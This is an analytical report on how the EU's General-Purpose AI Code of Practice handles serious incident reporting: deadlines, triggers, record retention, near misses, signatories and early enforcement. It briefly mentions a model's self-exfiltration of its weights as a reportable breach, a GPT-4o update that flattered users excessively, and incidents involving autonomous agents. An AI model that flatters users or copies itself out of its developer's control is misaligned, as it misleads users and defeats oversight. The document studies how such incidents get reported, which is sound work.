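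### Keeping records for 36 months

Under Measure II.12.4, Signatories would keep the data they produced under the Commitment for at least 36 months, up from 12, without prejudice to EU data protection law. Respondents had told the Chairs that 12 months was too short, but the Chairs did not explain why they chose 36.

The Measure also specified when the retention period begins, which the second draft had left open. It runs from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. In the infrastructure example, the Signatory could delete its initial report three years after 3 March, but would have to keep a final report dated 9 July for four months longer. A Signatory that discovered an incident two years after it happened would still have to keep its new records for a full three years.

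With this change, a Signatory would have to keep documents from August 2025 until August 2028, two years after enforcement began.

However, the period for keeping incident files does not depend on how long the model stays in use. Under Measure II.15.1, Signatories would keep other documents, such as the Model Report on each model's risks, until at least 12 months after they retired the model. If a model stayed on the market for five years, its provider would keep the Model Report for at least six years, but could delete the file on a death that occurred in the first year while people were still using the model.

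## The final Code of July 2025: reworded triggers, five-year retention and use since

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025, four months after the third draft. Serious incident reporting became Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote as Chairs of three of the four working groups. The Chairs kept the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days but reworded their triggers and extended the retention period from 36 months to five years.

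The Chairs attached a summary of their reasons to the incident commitment in the March draft, but not to Commitment 9 in the final Code. Comments on the third draft from industry and civil society suggest reasons for a few of the changes, but the reasons for the rest are undocumented.

### What triggers a report

| Deadline | Harm in the third draft | Harm in the final text | Is suspicion enough? |
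|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | Not in the third draft; yes in the final text |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or (self-)exfiltration of its weights | Serious cybersecurity breach, including (self-)exfiltration and cyberattacks | Not in the third draft; yes in the final text |
| 10 days | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | Death | Yes in both |
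| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | The same, with "mental and/or physical" added to health | Yes in both |

The third draft required an "incident or malfunction" of the model to have led to the harm. Measure 9.3 requires only that the model's "involvement" led to it, directly or indirectly. The difference matters most for misuse. If a criminal gets malware from a model and uses it in an attack, the model has arguably not malfunctioned, but it was certainly involved. However, the glossary still gives the Act's definitions priority, and Article 3(49) requires an incident or malfunctioning, so a Signatory could argue that the attack was not a serious incident. The Chairs again did not explain how indirect the link can be.

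The Chairs also deleted the word "immediately", without giving a reason. In the third draft, as in Article 73, the duty was to report immediately, and the number of days was only an outer limit. Now a Signatory that has all the facts about a death on day 1 can cite Measure 9.3 to justify reporting on day 10. This would still be risky, because Commitment 9 and Article 55 both require reports "without undue delay".

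Under all four deadlines, a Signatory must now report if it establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. This closes the gap that the third draft had left for infrastructure failures. For deaths, the new standard may be slightly more lenient, because any suspicion of a causal link was enough in that draft. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, also treats reasonable suspicion as a trigger for infrastructure failures. act legal mentions suspicion only for infrastructure failures and deaths, but the Code also applies it to cybersecurity breaches and the 15-day harms.

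Industry had asked for the opposite. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes limiting mandatory reports to "confirmed serious incidents". It argues that the Act covers only confirmed incidents, and that the limit would give companies more legal clarity and let them save resources for the most important cases. The legal argument is weak, because Article 55 does not contain the word "confirmed" and under Article 73 suspicion is enough for high-risk systems. The practical argument is better, since a two-day deadline falls when a company's engineers are busiest with the incident, although the initial report can be incomplete.

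### How the new wording moves the deadlines

Suppose a maintenance assistant built on a Signatory's model wrongly tells a technician that a machine is safe to open, and the resulting accident paralyses him. The Signatory learns on 1 June that its model was involved. Under the third draft, the injury would have counted as grave harm to physical integrity, and the report would have been due by 11 June. The injury counts as serious harm to health under the final text, so the Signatory has until 16 June.

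The five extra days are a small loss, and the Chairs removed the overlap between the 10-day and 15-day descriptions. The 10-day deadline now covers the same harm as in Article 73. The Chairs did not explain the change, but this is probably why they made it.

The new distinction between injury and death creates a smaller problem. If the technician dies on 20 June, a literal reading of Measure 9.3 would put the deadline at 11 June, before his death. It makes more sense to start a new 10-day period when the Signatory learns of the death, making the report due by 30 June. A Signatory might reply that it has already reported the accident and can mention the death in its next four-weekly update, which would be due by 14 July if it filed the initial report on 16 June.

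For cybersecurity breaches, the Chairs changed when the five-day reporting period starts. In the third draft, it started when the Signatory became aware of the incident; in the final text, it starts when the Signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. For example, a Signatory might find intruders in its network on day 0 and establish on day 6 that they reached its model's weights. Under the third draft, its report would have been due on day 5, before it knew that its model was involved. Under the final text, the report would be due on day 11, if being aware of the model's involvement means having established it.

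The deadline is less clear if the company has good reason to suspect on day 2 that the intruders reached the weights. Measure 9.3 requires a report even on reasonable suspicion, but the deadline still runs from when the Signatory becomes "aware" of its model's involvement.

In many cases this causes no difficulty, because a company can know that its model was involved and only suspect that it caused the harm. A company that knows its model runs a hospital's triage assistant has to count the deadline from that knowledge, even if it is still investigating why the patient died. In the breach, though, the model's involvement is in doubt. On a literal reading, the company would have to report from day 2 but would have no deadline until day 6, and if it never confirmed its suspicion, it would never have one.

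That would greatly weaken the suspicion standard. The better reading is that a reasonable suspicion of involvement counts as awareness, which would make the report due on day 7. Recital (i) of the chapter supports this, because it requires Signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that waited until day 11 could argue from the wording, but would also have to explain why waiting nine days to report was not undue delay.

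The new wording also reads as if the Chairs wrote it mainly for attacks carried out by or with the model. It requires the model's involvement to have "led to" the breach, but when someone steals the weights, the model is the target rather than the cause. The Chairs clearly meant to include theft, though, since they list it.

### Finding, describing and closing an incident

In the third draft, every method of finding incidents was only an example. Under Measure 9.1, Signatories have to do two things:

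- review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases;
- make it easier for downstream firms, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

The Chairs added firms that modify the model to the second group and dropped dark web forums from the outside sources. A Signatory can no longer rely on news reports alone. The requirement to encourage outside reports is well founded because no single party sees every incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites research estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft in the United States were reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

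Signatories must also "consider" the methods in Measure 3.5 for post-market monitoring, which means watching how a model behaves after its release. The measure lists eleven examples, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and checks on reasoning that the model's users cannot see. The final text drops the third draft's condition that log analysis be "commercially feasible", but a signatory may still decide against log analysis after considering it.

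This flexibility is close to the request in the industry submission to encourage companies to consider a range of techniques without prescribing any. The Chairs did not accept the submission's other point, that monitoring finished products overlaps with the Act's rules for AI systems. If a Signatory offers products built on its own model, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model in those products too.

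The contents of a report are largely the same as in the third draft, but Signatories may now redact them, though only as far as other EU law requires. A company cannot redact a passage merely because it is embarrassing. In the triage case, the provider might have to remove the patient's name and medical details. Those details may be the inputs that explain the model's mistake, so a lawful redaction could leave the AI Office with a root cause analysis that it cannot check.

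The final Code kept near misses but weakened the requirement. Under the March draft, a Signatory would have listed any known cases in which a similar incident had nearly happened. Under the final text, it reports patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A provider could therefore report that its filters had blocked 4,000 similar requests in the previous month, without describing any of them. The industry submission had proposed making near-miss reporting voluntary, on the grounds that its scope was unclear and went beyond the Act. The Chairs may have chosen the weaker wording as a compromise. They also defined "near miss" for the first time.

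Near misses gained a role in Measure 1.3. A Signatory must now reassess its Safety and Security Framework if they suggest that its model's systemic risks are unacceptable, even if they involved another company's similar model. Commitment 9 still does not require a Signatory to report a near miss, such as police catching someone who got weapon instructions from a model. But if the Signatory changes its Framework because of one, it must record why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

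Measure 9.3 also clarifies the deadline for reporting similar incidents together. A Signatory may add later incidents to its report on the first, as long as it meets the deadline for the first. If it learns on 3 March that its model was involved in a death, and on 9 March that the model was involved in a similar one, it can cover both in a single report due by 13 March. The third draft allowed joint reports without specifying which deadline applied.

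The glossary now defines when an incident is "resolved", which determines when the four-weekly updates stop and the 60 days for the final report begin. The Signatory must have adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. This solves the problem that stolen weights posed in the third draft. But it also gives the Signatory considerable control over when its updates end, because the definition doesn't require it to show that the measures work.

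The final Code keeps the statement that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing" and places it in recital (j). In March it was only possible material for a recital. act legal compares this principle to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction, but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting. The AI Office receives the reports and can also propose penalties, and recital (j) contains no promise of leniency. Although reporting is a legal duty here, the company is the first to judge whether its model was involved, and fear of a fine could influence that judgement.

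### Five years for incident files, ten for model documentation

Under Measure 9.4, Signatories keep all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years. As in the third draft, the period runs from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. Documents from August 2025, when the legal duty began, must therefore be kept until at least August 2030, four years after the AI Office's enforcement powers begin. The final text also refers to information Signatories "gathered" rather than data they "produced", a useful change because it more clearly covers complaints and evidence from other people.

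The Chairs did not explain why they chose five years. Respondents had complained about the original 12 months, but neither the industry submission nor CAIDP's published summary of its comments on the third draft covers retention. CAIDP's main objection was that the draft made assessing fundamental rights risks optional.

Measure 10.1 separately requires signatories to keep technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, regardless of any incidents. This documentation covers the model's architecture, its use in AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. Under the third draft, signatories had to keep a model's main documents until 12 months after its retirement. The ten-year rule requires longer retention for any model that stays on the market for less than nine years, which probably means nearly all of them.

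Either period can end first. If a model goes on the market on 1 October 2025, the provider must keep its technical documentation until 1 October 2035. If the model contributes to a death on 1 March 2026, the provider may delete the earliest incident records in March 2031, even if people are still using the model. If the death happens on 1 March 2032, the provider must keep the incident file until at least March 2037, and for the final 17 months investigators might have the file without the documents that describe how the model worked. A rule requiring providers to keep both sets of documents until the later date would have avoided this.

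### Signatories, the template and company practice

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, and xAI, which has signed only this chapter. Commitment 9 applies only to the few signatories that have models with systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they have not promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

The Commission's reporting template of November 2025 is available as a PDF and a Word file. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. This omission is odd because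 an incident that takes six months to resolve could produce seven or eight reports.

Companies had published little about their own procedures by then. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found no serious incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The companies may still have had one. The Code requires Signatories to set up reporting processes, but not to publish them.

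OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, staff on call and protocols specific to AI safety incidents. It could also withdraw a model update worldwide, and had done so when an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The final Code covers serious harm to mental health, so a similar fault could now require a report within 15 days, but only if it seriously harmed someone.

Several of these companies do publish reports on criminals and state-backed groups that misuse their models. The reports are informative, but each company chooses which cases to include and when to publish. Under their information-sharing agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other. Neither practice gives the AI Office an account of a particular incident within days.

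The Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. On 17 July 2026 it discussed how data on the real-world use of models could support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Any common practice that results will also affect incident reporting, because Measure 9.1 relies on the same monitoring methods.

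### OpenAI's report and the Commission's response

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since enforcement began in August 2026, breaking the rules can cost a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

By early September, OpenAI had filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026) discusses what appears to be the same incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act did require a report but may not cover future incidents.

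Such disagreement is likely whenever an incident does not clearly cause one of the four harms in Article 3(49). But as a Signatory, OpenAI had promised to report any serious cybersecurity breach resulting from its model's involvement.

The Commission responded to incidents involving OpenAI's autonomous AI agents with an unusually direct warning. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

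*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, on its enforcement work and on recent AI incidents.
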